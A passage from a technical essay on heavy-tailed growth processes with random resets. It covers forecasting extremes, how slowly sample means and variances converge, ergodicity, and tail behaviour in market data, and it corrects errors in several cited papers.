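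Noise does the same in continuous time. Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting*, study a quantity whose growth rate fluctuates randomly around an average and which resets at a constant rate. They find that the mean settles if the reset rate exceeds the average growth rate, however strong the noise. The second moment settles only if the reset rate exceeds twice the growth rate plus the variance of the noise. In one of their illustrations the growth rate is 0.05, the noise variance 0.02 and the reset rate 0.16. The mean then settles at 1.45 and the second moment at 4. Raising the noise variance to 0.06 would leave the mean unchanged at all times but would make the second moment grow without limit. (Their general formula has a misprint for orders above 1. The special cases they use for the second moment are correct.)

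### The explosion threshold

At the threshold (1 − r)μ = 1, g₁ equals 1, and the mean gains exactly r at every step:

$$M_1(t)=1+rt.$$

With growth fixed at 10% per step, the threshold for the mean is a reset probability of r = 1/11, where the mean grows without bound, but slowly. The table compares this threshold with lower and higher reset probabilities.

| Reset probability r | Mean after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | Long run |
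|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.76 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.10 | 1.86 | 6.71 | 9.94 | 10 |
| 1/11 (threshold) | 1.91 | 10.1 | 46.5 | infinite |
| 0.08 | 1.97 | 18.6 | 2,980 | infinite |

Over ten steps the four cases are nearly indistinguishable, so a forecaster could ignore the threshold and small errors in r. Over 500 steps, the forecast of the mean is almost 800 times larger at r = 0.08 than at r = 0.12, so a small error in r greatly changes the forecast.

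At the threshold, where (1 − r)μ = 1, the mean grows linearly, as Stojkoski and colleagues correctly state. Manrubia and Zanette write that it stays constant, because their argument multiplies the mean by (1 − r)μ at each step but leaves out the copies that reset, which add r. Their own exact formula for the mean, a few lines earlier in the paper, tends to 1 + rt as (1 − r)μ approaches 1. The mistake does not affect the tail exponent, but correcting it shows that growth and resets do not balance exactly at the threshold, since the mean still rises there. The 2021 paper wrongly includes the threshold among the cases in which a moment grows exponentially.

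The case μ = 2 and r = 1/2 lies at the threshold. Its long-run distribution gives x the value 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. These are the prizes and probabilities of the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in the proceedings of the St Petersburg academy in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. Every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay much to play.

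The reset process at time t corresponds to a game that ends after at most t tosses and pays 2^t if no heads has come up. Its expected prize is 1 + t/2. A bank that can pay at most 2⁴⁰ ducats, about a trillion, therefore has to charge 21 ducats to break even on average, although half of all games pay a single ducat. Doubling the maximum payout adds only half a ducat to this price. Similarly, the mean of a reset process at the threshold grows only as the logarithm of the largest value the process can reach.

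### Forecasting from the present value

So far x has started at 1. A forecaster usually knows the present value and wants to forecast h steps ahead. The present value matters only if no reset happens in those steps. This has probability (1 − r)^h, and x then grows to xμ^h. The expected value of the kth power is

$$\langle x_{t+h}^{\,k}\rangle=\frac{r}{1-g_k}+\left(x^k-\frac{r}{1-g_k}\right)g_k^{\,h}.$$

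In the running example, the mean forecast is 10 + (x − 10) × 0.99^h. It rises with the horizon when x is below 10, falls when x is above 10, and stays at 10 when x is 10. The table shows forecasts made when x is 100.

| Steps ahead | Chance of no reset | Value if no reset | Median forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 110 | 110 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 53% | 177 | 177 | 94.7 |
| 7 | 48% | 195 | 1.8 | 93.9 |
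| 22 | 9.8% | 814 | 1.8 | 82.1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 11,700 | 1.8 | 64.5 |
| 230 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 330 billion | 1.8 | 18.9 |

The median forecast drops from 177 at six steps to 1.8 at seven, because the chance of at least one reset passes one half. The mean forecast barely changes. At seven steps it is 94, even though x will be either 195 or below 2.

How long the present value affects a forecast depends on the quantity being forecast. Forecasts from two different present values assign any event probabilities that differ by at most 0.9^h, which is below 10% after 22 steps. The difference between their means shrinks as 0.99^h and takes 230 steps to fall below 10% of its initial size. The difference between their second moments grows as 1.089^h. At every long horizon, the expected square is about 4,700 times as large starting from 100 as starting from 1, so the variance forecast still depends heavily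 on the present value even when the probabilities of events barely do.

Only the current value x helps with forecasting. The chance of a reset in the next step is 10% whether the current burst has lasted two steps or fifty, and the average wait is always ten steps. This follows from the assumption of a constant reset probability. If resets became more likely as x grew, a high x would be a warning of a crash. The timing of a crash is unpredictable, but its size is known from x, since a reset from 100 always lowers x by 99.

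### Predicting large events

Whether x will exceed some high level X in h steps is a yes-or-no question, and the model gives an exact answer to how well the present value predicts it. If X is no larger than μ^h, the present value is useless, because only the steps still to come decide whether x reaches X. If X is larger than μ^h, x must already be at least X/μ^h and then avoid a reset for all h steps. A forecaster who raises an alarm whenever x is at least X/μ^h catches every event. For forecasts ten steps ahead, this gives the following:

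| Level X | Chance that x is at least X | Alarm when x is at least | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 7.2% | 4.2 | 14% | 35% |
| about 100 | 0.57% | 41 | 1.1% | 35% |
| about 1,000 | 0.046% | 405 | 0.085% | 35% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that an alarm precedes. It falls as the level rises, so by this measure larger events are easier to predict. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% at every level, so it shows no difference in predictability with size. In much of the research on whether extremes are predictable, the answer depends on this choice of measure and on what counts as an event.

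Researchers in physics and climate science mostly use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate, the share of events that an alarm precedes, against the false-alarm rate as the forecaster raises alarms more readily. Hallerberg and Kantz (2008), in *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?*, applied it to sudden jumps between successive values of independent random numbers. They used a low current value as the warning, since it makes a large jump more likely. Larger jumps were easier to predict for normally distributed numbers and harder for power-law numbers, with no clear difference for exponentially distributed ones. In the power-law case, a large jump nearly always happens because the next value is enormous, and the current value has almost no bearing on that. They concluded that large events in power-law processes will probably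 remain unpredictable.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to the reset model, whose values depend strongly on one another. A growth step adds a tenth of the current value, so x can jump up by 100 or more only if it is already at least 1,000, and from there it does so with probability 90%. The two power laws that Hallerberg and Kantz plotted, with tail exponents of 3 and 9, also had far thinner tails than the running example.

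In a companion paper, *How does the quality of a prediction depend on the magnitude*, Hallerberg and Kantz (2008) predicted instead whether the next value would exceed a threshold. They used autoregressive series, in which each value is a fraction of the previous one (here 0.75) plus a random shock. Larger events were now easier to predict for all three distributions. The power-law result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could only repeat the normal one. They made the power-law series by replacing the largest value of a normal series with the largest of a set of power-law numbers, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. This preserves each value's rank, so the top 1% occur at the same moments in both series, and any alarm rule works equally well on both.

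Bódai and Franzke (2017), in *Predictability of fat-tailed extremes*, tested how well extremes can be predicted in series with power-law tails. When the random shocks had a power-law tail and were added to the series, larger events were harder to predict. When the power law came from the dynamics, with shocks proportional to the current value so that the series grew and shrank multiplicatively, larger events were easier to predict. The trends still went in opposite directions when they built one process of each kind with the same stationary distribution, so that distribution can't determine whether a quantity's extremes are predictable. They conjecture that multiplicative noise always makes larger extremes easier to predict, based on case studies of linear equations without resets. The reset model agrees with this conjecture on the ROC measure.

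Bódai and Franzke also found that the trend can reverse when the forecaster knows only whether the current value is above or below its median. With this cruder warning signal, larger events in a multiplicative process became harder to predict.

*On the optimal prediction of extreme events in heavy-tailed time series* (Verma, Stoev and Chen, 2024) studies the best precision forecasters can achieve if they may raise alarms only as often as events occur. As events become rarer, this precision approaches the tail-dependence coefficient, which is the chance that the future value is extreme given that the predictor is equally extreme. In the reset model the coefficient is (1 − r)^h, or 35% at ten steps, and raising an alarm whenever x is already at least X achieves it. For two normally distributed variables that are not perfectly correlated, the coefficient is zero, so almost every alarm for a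 sufficiently extreme event is false. Larger events in such series are nevertheless easier to predict on the ROC measure. Most alarms can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate falls very fast, because the events become rare even faster.

Verma and colleagues show that, for a large class of heavy-tailed series, the latest observation alone is the best predictor of extremes, as it is in the reset model. They tested their methods on satellite measurements of X-rays from solar flares and found that a good forecast has to allow for both heavy tails and long memory. Complex machine-learning methods had not beaten simpler ones on this problem. *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (Bobbia and Stoev, 2026) extends the theory to several predictors at once and matches the best existing results for the strongest class of flares. In some of its models the precision approaches 100%, because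 the predictors capture every hidden factor behind the event. By contrast, no measurable quantity in the reset model carries information about the next reset.

If a data set mixes different kinds of units, knowing a unit's kind can improve forecasts, especially of extreme events. *Predictability of extreme events in social media* (2014) finds that extreme levels of attention to online items are easier to predict than ordinary ones, because groups of items differ in their tails. The same effect appears in the reset model when units differ in their reset probability r. If growth is 10% per step, then in the long run a unit with r = 0.05 is 14 times as likely as a unit with r = 0.1 to be above 100, and 52 times as likely to be above 1,000.

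Bódai (2014), in *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, found that extremes were easier to predict in a very simple model of the atmosphere, and regards this pattern as typical but not universal. Weather forecasters often say that extremes are harder to predict, and Bódai suggested that errors in the forecasting models may explain the difference.

Size may also be the wrong basis for comparing bursts. Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning*, trained a model on simulated turbulence and measured how far ahead it could forecast each of 211 extreme bursts better than the long-run distribution could. Most bursts became unpredictable beyond one or two Lyapunov times (the time in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold), but a few were predictable more than four Lyapunov times ahead. Those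 few came from groups of vortices that held together for longer. *Noise-Induced Predictability Redistribution Across Forecast Horizons of Extreme Events in Chaotic Dynamics* (2026) also treats predictability as depending on the definition of the event, the observed warning signal and the lead time. In the reset model, two bursts at the same height always have the same distribution of future heights. If some real bursts predictably outlasted others of the same height, the assumption of a constant reset probability would be wrong, and forecasts could improve on the ones above.

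## Why the average of a finite record misses the true mean

The forecasts so far used the true values of μ and r. A forecaster who has only a record of past values will usually average it and treat the result as the true mean. In the running example, this average is too low about nine times out of ten, and even very long records help only a little.

### Simulations of the running example

Zanette and Manrubia simulated the running example for 10,000 steps. At each step they computed the accumulated average, the mean of all values of x so far. This average drifted downwards most of the time and jumped up whenever a large burst occurred. The mean of x relaxes towards 10 within about 100 steps, so the expected accumulated average after 10,000 steps is 9.9, but the simulated average was far from that.

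The average of the accumulated averages from a million simulation runs matched the theory very well at short times. At later times a sizeable gap opened, and it shrank only very slowly as the runs got longer.

The average agrees with the true mean early on because the runs still cover the whole range of values that x can take. The chance that a run has not reset after t steps is 0.9^t, so until about step 130 a million runs will usually include at least one that has not reset. After that, the highest possible values still count towards the true mean, but they occur in fewer than one run in a million.

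### The part of the mean that a sample does not contain

Take N independent draws from the long-run distribution. The expected number of draws at or above a size X is N·X^(−α), which falls to 1 at X = N^(1/α). A typical sample has few values beyond that point, or none. Values at or above X make up a share X^(−(α−1)) of the mean, so the share that the sample misses is roughly

$$\text{unseen share of the mean}\;\approx\;N^{-(1-1/\alpha)}.$$

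In the running example, the exponent 1 − 1/α is 0.095. A million draws rarely go far above 270,000, and values beyond that make up 27% of the true mean, so the average of a million draws typically falls about 27% short. Reducing the shortfall to 10% takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ draws, and reducing it to 1% takes about 9 × 10²⁰. Halving the shortfall takes about 1,400 times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

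The exponent rises quickly as α moves away from 1. If r is 0.12 instead of 0.10, α is 1.34 and the average of a million draws falls only 3% short of the true mean.

A time series gives less information about the mean than the same number of independent draws, because its large values come in clusters. A run of 10,000 steps contains about 1,000 bursts, and each burst reaches a value X with probability X^(−α). N in the formula is therefore the number of bursts, not the number of steps. With 1,000 bursts, the cutoff is about 520 and the unseen share is 52%, so one run typically gives about half the true mean. Zanette and Manrubia's million runs contain about a billion bursts, and the formula still predicts a shortfall of 14%.

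These are order-of-magnitude estimates. About 37% of samples contain no value above the cutoff N^(1/α). The others contain at least one, and if it is far enough above the cutoff, it raises the average above the true mean.

### Stable laws

In the first half of the twentieth century, Paul Lévy and other mathematicians worked out a theory for the average of random draws with infinite variance. Its main result is the generalised central limit theorem. Zanette and Manrubia incorrectly wrote that "there is no formal theory" for such averages, and pointed to heuristic methods and to extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest values.

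Let Y₁, Y₂, … be independent variables that can't fall below some minimum. They have a mean m, and their chance of exceeding a large y is close to c·y^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. If Sₙ is the sum of the first n, then

$$\frac{S_n-nm}{n^{1/\alpha}}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{a stable law with exponent }\alpha .$$

A stable law keeps its shape when independent copies are added, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The normal curve is the stable law with α = 2. Dividing the sum by n shows that the error of the average shrinks as n^(−(1−1/α)), the same rate as in the shortfall formula.

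When α is below 2, the limiting distribution has a power-law tail with the same exponent α as a single observation, so averaging does not remove the heavy tail. If only the right tail is heavy, the limiting distribution is also skewed, and the chance that the average lies below the true mean tends to 1/α. This chance is 90% in the running example, compared with 50% for a normal distribution.

The theorem requires independent terms, but successive values of x are dependent. Splitting the series at each reset gives independent bursts. A burst that peaks at 1.1^m adds 1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1^m = 11 × 1.1^m − 10 to the sum of the series. For large bursts this total is about 11 times the peak, so it has the same tail exponent as the peak, 1.11. The mean burst total is 100 and the mean length is 10, so the long-run average is 10.

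The theorem, applied to 1,000 bursts, gives the distribution of averages over runs of 10,000 steps. The median is about 5, and only about one run in 25 has an average within 10% of the true mean. Nine runs in ten have averages below 10. The averages of the remaining tenth have a mean of about 54, which brings the mean over all runs back to about 10.

| Record | Independent units | Unseen share of the mean | Median of the average |
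|---|---|---|---|
| one run of 10,000 steps | 1,000 bursts | 52% | 5.2 |
| one run of a million steps | 100,000 bursts | 33% | 6.9 |
| a million independent draws | 1 million | 27% | 7.8 |
| a million runs of 10,000 steps | 1 billion bursts | 14% | 8.6 |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ independent draws | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10% | 9.2 |

The medians in the last column come from the stable law. They are slightly higher than the shortfall formula implies, but the two methods agree on how slowly the average approaches the true mean.

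When μ is constant, the running example violates one condition of the theorem, which is that the product of y^α and the chance of exceeding y settles at a constant. The tail goes down in steps, so the product keeps moving between 0.9 and 1, and the rescaled sums never approach a single law. They do approach a limit along sequences of n that grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), or 1.11, at a time, but the limit depends slightly on where the sequence starts. The effect is small here, and the medians above use the average height of the steps. The steps are much larger in the St Petersburg game, where the prizes double. If the growth factor varies continuously from one time step to the next, the tail has no steps and there is a single limit.

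Taleb (2020) writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the sample mean rarely matches the true mean of a skewed heavy-tailed variable. Instead of averaging, he recommends estimating the tail exponent first and calculating the mean from it.

### How much data would be enough

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure of how fast averaging works for a given distribution and a given amount of data. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n independent observations, which is the average distance between the sum and its expected value. For a normal distribution, M(n) grows as √n. Taleb's measure κ (kappa) is defined by

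$$M(n)=M(1)\,n^{1/(2-\kappa)}.$$

Averaging works as well as it does for the normal curve when κ is 0, and does not help at all when κ is 1, because the sum's deviation then grows as fast as n. A stable law has κ = 2 − α for every n. For other distributions κ changes with n, which is why the measure is useful. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 has finite variance, so its κ approaches 0 as n grows, but it is 0.47 for two observations and still 0.28 for a hundred. With α = 1.25, κ is 0.83 for two observations and 0.77 for a hundred, against a limit of 0.75. In the running example the limit is 0.89. Taleb puts κ at about 0.2 for the S&P 500 stock index and between 0.3 and 0.7 for single stocks.

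To translate κ into a sample size, Taleb asks how many observations are needed for an average as reliable as that of 30 normal observations with the same M(1). The paper uses a shortcut in which the 30 is raised to the power 1/(1 − κ). This does not follow from the definition. If M(n) grows as n^(1/(2−κ)), the error of the average shrinks as n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)), and matching it to the normal error 30^(−1/2) gives

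$$n=30^{\frac{2-\kappa}{2(1-\kappa)}}.$$

The shortcut exponent is too large whenever κ is above 0. For a Student t distribution with α = 3, which is symmetric and bell-shaped with power-law tails, Taleb reports that 120 observations are needed to match 30 normal ones, but the paper's exact formula for M(n) gives 44. For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, Taleb reports 543, but the corrected calculation gives about 60.

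Taleb's published sample sizes for the "80/20" distribution, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, differ widely. The 2018 paper gives over 10⁹ times as many observations as the normal distribution needs. The book's main text gives 10¹¹ observations to match 30 normal ones, and Taleb and colleagues give 10¹⁴.

Part of the spread comes from the shortcut behind the 2018 figure, and part comes from the tail exponent. A Pareto distribution with exactly an 80/20 split has α = 1.16, but the 2018 paper uses 1.14 and the paper by Taleb and colleagues uses 1.13. When α is this close to 1, small changes in it greatly change the required number of observations. For stable laws with a tail on one side, Taleb's book gives 1.9 × 10¹⁴ at α = 1.125 and 1.9 million at α = 1.25.

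The remaining reason is that the comparisons hold different quantities equal. The 2018 definition gives both distributions the same mean absolute deviation for a single observation. The numbers in the book's table correspond to giving both the same scale parameter, a constant in the formula for stable laws. With equal scale parameters, a single observation from the stable law with α = 1.125 has a mean absolute deviation seven times that of the normal distribution. Making up for that multiplies the required sample by 7⁹, or about 40 million. The required sample at α = 1.125 is therefore 1.9 × 10¹⁴ observations with equal scale parameters, compared with 4.4 million with equal mean absolute deviations.

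| Calculation for an "80/20" distribution | Tail exponent | Observations to match 30 normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb's book, equal scale parameter | 1.125 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| same method, exact 80/20 split | 1.16 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2018 definition without the shortcut | 1.14 | 1.6 million |
| same method, exact 80/20 split | 1.16 | 350,000 |

The 2018 definition seems the fairer comparison because it measures only the effect of averaging. It still gives a required sample more than 10,000 times the size needed for a normal variable, so Taleb's practical warning holds. But figures such as 10¹⁴ depend heavily on conventions, so it is misleading to quote them as a property of the 80/20 rule.

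### What "non-ergodic" means

In the running example, the time average converges to the true mean, 10. Physicists nevertheless often describe processes like this one as non-ergodic, a word that suggests the average of one long record never approaches the true mean. Stojkoski and colleagues use it in the subtitle of their paper on multiplicative growth with resets. Zanette and Manrubia write that self-averaging, the convergence of averages to a definite value, also fails when the mean is finite and the variance infinite.

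Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Genuine and spurious (non-)ergodicity in single particle tracking*, give the classical definition that a process is ergodic for a quantity if the quantity's time average approaches its ensemble average in the stationary distribution as the record grows longer. They stress that researchers have to check this separately for each quantity.

In the reset model, when α is above 1, the total of x over a burst and the length of a burst both have finite means. By the law of large numbers, the average total per burst converges to 100 and the average length to 10, so the time average of x converges to their ratio, 10. Infinite variance slows this convergence but does not prevent it. When α is 1 or less, the mean total per burst is infinite and the time average grows without limit.

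How well a finite record estimates an average depends on the quantity being averaged. The share of time that x spends above 100 converges for every α, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. In the running example, the error of the average of √x shrinks at the same rate, but the average of x² does not converge, so the sample variance is even less reliable than the sample mean.

The time between resets also matters. Barkai, Flaquer-Galmés and Méndez (2023), in *Ergodic properties of Brownian motion under stochastic resetting*, studied a randomly diffusing particle that returns to its starting point at random times. If the mean time between resets is finite, time averages behave in the standard way. If it is infinite, the particle keeps spreading out, no ordinary stationary distribution exists, and the standard theory no longer applies. The running example has a finite mean time between resets,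 ten steps, but because its growth is exponential, a finite mean also requires α above 1.

### Tests that give the wrong answer

Some common tests for ergodicity can mislead when applied to processes with resets. One test compares the mean squared distance from the starting point, averaged across many particles, with the mean squared distance between positions a fixed time apart, averaged along one particle's path. Wang and colleagues show that diffusion with resets fails this test although it is ergodic. After a long time, the second measure is twice the first, because it compares two random positions while the first measures distance from a fixed point. The two measures agree if the first also compares positions at two late moments.

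Another test divides the variance of the time average across many records by its squared mean. This ratio should tend to zero if all records end up with the same average. *Statistical properties of stochastic functionals under general resetting* (Méndez and Flaquer-Galmés, 2025) proves that it does for a wide range of quantities whenever the moments of the time between resets are finite. But the proof assumes that the quantity's running total grows as a power of time between resets. In the running example the total grows exponentially, and the ratio rises to roughly 10¹⁴ after 500 steps. Almost all of that comes from runs with hardly any resets, which are too rare for anyone to observe. The time averages of nearly all runs still converge to 10, so this test would wrongly classify the process as non-ergodic.

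Zanette and Manrubia also use "transient non-ergodicity" to mean that a single series takes longer to produce its first large value than independent draws do, because it has to pass through many smaller bursts first.

### Growth rates and finite ensembles

Other papers use "ergodicity breaking" for a difference between the growth rate of the mean and that of a single copy. The standard example is geometric Brownian motion, in which a quantity grows at an average rate μ (not a growth factor per step) while random noise of variance σ² per unit of time pushes its growth up and down. The mean over infinitely many copies grows at rate μ. Any single copy, observed for long enough, grows at rate μ − σ²/2, because a gain and a loss of the same percentage together leave it smaller. Peters and Klein (2018), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, use μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, so the true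 mean grows by about 5% per unit of time while a typical copy shrinks by about 5%.

Peters and Klein studied the average of a finite number N of independent copies of a multiplicative growth process, such as an investor's money spread over N independent assets. At first the average follows the true mean, but eventually it shrinks at the same rate as a single copy, however large N is. The average cannot exceed the largest copy. Luck raises the logarithm of that copy's size only in proportion to √t, while the downward drift lowers it in proportion to t, so the drift eventually outweighs the luck.

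The average of N copies departs from the true mean early, even when N is large. In Peters and Klein's simulations, where every copy started at 1, the typical average differed from the true mean by 1 after a time of about 9.5 + 3.9 ln N. That time was about 9 units for one copy and about 36 for 1,024 copies. Each doubling of N added less than three units. Sidney Redner had argued in 1990 that it takes about e^τ copies for the average to follow the true mean for a time τ. Peters and Klein find the same logarithmic pattern over long times, but the average starts to drift away sooner than Redner's argument implies.

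The same effect explains why Zanette and Manrubia's million runs agreed with the theory only at first. In both cases, the true mean increasingly depends on copies too rare to appear in the ensemble.

### Geometric Brownian motion with resets

Stojkoski and colleagues added resets at rate r to geometric Brownian motion. They found that, for any finite N, the growth rate of the average of N copies tends to zero over a long time, because resets keep returning each copy to its starting value. If r is below μ, the true mean grows at rate μ − r, so the two growth rates remain different. If r is above μ, as in the running example, the true mean settles at a finite value and its growth rate also tends to zero.

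They also asked how long the average of N copies stays close to the true mean. They define a critical time at which the standard deviation of the average of N copies is as large as the true mean itself. What happens depends on the reset rate:

| Regime | Reset rate | Tail exponent | Critical time for N copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | r < μ | α < 1 | about ln N / (r + σ²) |
| unstable | μ < r < 2μ + σ² | 1 < α < 2 | about ln N / (2μ + σ² − r) |
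| stable | r > 2μ + σ² | α > 2 | none, if N is large enough |

In the frozen regime, a small fraction of the copies ends up with most of the total. The name comes from physicist Bernard Derrida's model of disordered materials, in which a system gets stuck in a few states. The top 1% of copies hold a steady share of the total in the stable regime, but in the unstable regime their share swings between low and high values as single copies shoot up and reset.

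For large N, the critical time is shortest when r equals μ, the explosion threshold. More frequent resets make the sample average fail sooner below this threshold and later above it.

The condition for the stable regime is weak because it requires only that the standard deviation of the average be smaller than the mean. With μ = 0.02, σ² = 0.01 and r = 0.06, an average over two copies satisfies it, but reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the mean takes 167 copies.

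The running example has no noise in its growth, and with α = 1.11 it is in the unstable regime. The critical time is 88 steps for a hundred copies and 204 steps for a million, so using ten thousand times as many copies extends the reliable period by only 116 steps.

After the critical time, the average of N copies in the model of Peters and Klein, which has no resets, falls further and further behind the true mean. In the running example, which has resets, the distribution of x settles, so at any late moment N copies amount to N independent draws. The average of a million copies is then typically about 7.8, however long one waits. Averaging the copies over time as well brings the result closer to the true mean of 10, because each copy keeps producing new bursts.

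## Why the sample variance does not settle

The sample variance of the running example does not settle at a finite value because the true variance is infinite. The variance calculated from any record is still finite, so that number alone does not reveal the problem.

### Growth with the length of the record

If x has tail exponent α, then x² has tail exponent α/2, because x² exceeds y exactly when x exceeds √y. When α is below 2, the squares therefore have an infinite mean, and their sum is about as large as its largest term. Squaring the largest of n values, which is of order n^(1/α), and dividing by n gives the size of the sample variance:

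$$s_n^2\;\sim\;n^{\,2/\alpha-1}.$$

In the running example the exponent is 0.81, so a record ten times as long multiplies the sample variance by about 6.4. The rescaled sum of squares follows a stable law with exponent α/2, and its median gives typical values:

| Record length | Typical sample variance | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 470 | 22 |
| 100,000 steps | 3,200 | 56 |
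| 1 million steps | 21,000 | 140 |
| 10 million steps | 130,000 | 360 |

Single runs scatter widely around these values. One run in ten has a variance at least 19 times the median, or more than 9,000 for runs of 10,000 steps.

On average, the largest burst accounts for 58% of the sum of squares. The last ten steps of a long burst contribute 85% of its sum of squares, because each step multiplies the square by 1.21. So about half of the sample variance comes from ten consecutive steps, and that share does not shrink as the record grows from ten thousand steps to ten million.

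Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal curve. For independent draws from a stable law with tail exponent α and infinite variance, *An Empirical Study of the Behaviour of the Sample Kurtosis* (2018) finds that the sample kurtosis grows in proportion to the sample size n, and that the average ratio of kurtosis to n tends to about 1 − α/2. This ratio would be 1/n if all the squared deviations were equal, and close to 1 if a single observation accounted for nearly all of their sum. At α = 1.11, the limit is about 0.45.

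### Tail exponents between 2 and 4

When α is between 2 and 4, the fourth moment is infinite and the squared values have a tail exponent between 1 and 2, so the sample variance converges slowly, as the sample mean does in the running example. Its error shrinks as n^(−(1−2/α)), so halving it takes 2^(α/(α−2)) times as much data.

| Tail exponent of x | Error of the sample variance shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
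|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | n^(−0.09) | 2,048 times as much |
| 2.5 | n^(−0.20) | 32 times |
| 3 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times |
| 3.5 | n^(−0.43) | 5 times |
| above 4 | n^(−0.50) | 4 times |

The sample variance is also more likely to fall below the true variance than above it. In long records, the chance that it falls below tends to 2/α, which is 67% at α = 3 and 80% at α = 2.5. In *What do we know about the second moment of financial markets?*, Grobys (2021) fitted a power law with tail exponent 1.58 to the daily variances of the S&P 500 stock index and drew 100,000 artificial samples of 500 values from it. The sample average was below the true mean in 66% of them, close to the 63% that the theory gives for very long samples.

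The usual error bar on a variance is the variance times √((K − 1)/n), where K is the kurtosis. For a normal distribution, K is 3, and ten years of daily returns (about 2,500) give a relative error of 2.8%. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 13.6 for S&P 500 daily returns, which raises the error to 7.1%. But the estimated tail exponent for the same data is 2.52, which would make the true kurtosis infinite and the formula invalid. Halving the error of a ten-year estimate would then take almost 300 years of data.

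When α is between 2 and 4, the sample kurtosis grows as n^(4/α−1). At α = 3, that is about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in data, and this growth slows the shrinking of the computed error bar to the correct rate, n^(−1/3). But the same few observations determine both the sample variance and its error bar, so a record that happens to contain no very large value gives a variance that is too low and an error bar that is too narrow.

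Grobys draws the stronger conclusion that an infinite variance of the variance, or infinite fourth moment, makes t-statistics, the standard test of whether an effect is real, specific to each sample. He suggests this may explain why so many published patterns in stock returns fail to replicate. His conclusion is too strong for a test on the mean of independent returns, because the t-statistic's distribution approaches the normal curve as the sample grows whenever the returns have finite variance. The infinite fourth moment is a more serious problem for tests on variances and correlations.

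### Single days in long price series

Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, plotted the sample second moment of daily changes in the logarithm of cotton prices, starting from two dates in 1900 and adding one day at a time. Neither curve seemed to approach a limit. He proposed that the true variance was infinite and that price changes followed a stable law with α of about 1.7, rather than discarding the large changes as outliers. Daily changes from 1900 to 1905 and from 1944 to 1958, and monthly changes from 1880 to 1940, all fitted the same curve after a change of scale. With α = 1.7, a record ten times as long would have a sample variance about 1.5 times as large.

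Taleb (2009), in *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant*, used far more data to argue that methods based on the variance fail for economic series. He took daily prices of 43 assets, including stock indices, currencies, interest-rate contracts, metals and farm products, over 16 to 56 years. For each asset, he calculated the share of the sum of fourth powers of the daily returns that came from the largest single day. With 10,000 normally distributed returns, this share would be about 0.6%.

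| Series | Years | Daily kurtosis | Share from the largest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 160 | 94% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 38 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 29 | 79% |
| Nikkei (Japanese stocks) | 23 | 53 | 72% |
| FTSE (British stocks) | 25 | 15 | 54% |
| Gold | 35 | 12 | 4% |
| Wheat | 49 | 5.6 | 2% |

The share exceeds half in seven of the 43 series. Across all 43, the median is 12% and the average is 23%. For independent draws with α = 3, the largest observation would supply about 40% on average in a very long record, so a power law of this kind produces shares above half from time to time.

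The S&P 500's largest daily move was almost certainly on 19 October 1987, when the index fell by about 20%. Leaving out that day would lower the kurtosis from 38 to about 9, but the day accounts for only about 5% of the index's variance over the 56 years. Silver's largest daily move accounts for 11% of its variance. In these markets, one day can largely determine the kurtosis, while the variance still depends on many days.

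The kurtosis of market returns counts against Mandelbrot's hypothesis that their variance is infinite. If returns followed a stable law with α = 1.7, sample kurtosis divided by the number of days would average 0.15. The ratio is about 0.003 for the S&P 500 and 0.014 for silver. Clusters of large moves lower it somewhat, but hardly by the factor of 50 needed to explain the S&P 500 figure. Among Taleb's series, only a contract on British short-term interest rates reaches 0.15, with a ratio of about 0.2.

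Taleb also reports that returns show no convergence to the normal curve when summed over 10 or 66 days. But in his table, the kurtosis of the S&P 500 falls from 38 for daily returns to 7.7 for 10-day returns and 5.1 for 66-day returns, and it falls similarly for most of the other series. This fall is weak evidence too, because 56 years contain only about 210 separate 66-day periods. If the fourth moment of daily returns is infinite, it remains infinite for sums of any length, even as the middle of the distribution becomes normal.

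A dominant observation can also be a mistake in the data. Grobys measured daily variances from each day's highest and lowest price in five markets. The top 1% of days accounted for between 18% and 23% of the total for the S&P 500, gold, crude oil and Bitcoin, but 73.5% for the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound. He concluded that this currency market produces more extreme events than Bitcoin. One day, 27 January 2012, accounts for about 69% of the exchange rate's total. Its recorded high was 1.57 dollars per pound, and its recorded low was 0.64, which is the same rate in pounds per dollar. Without that day, the top 1% would account for about 16% of the total, less than in the other four markets.

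### How heavy the tails of returns are

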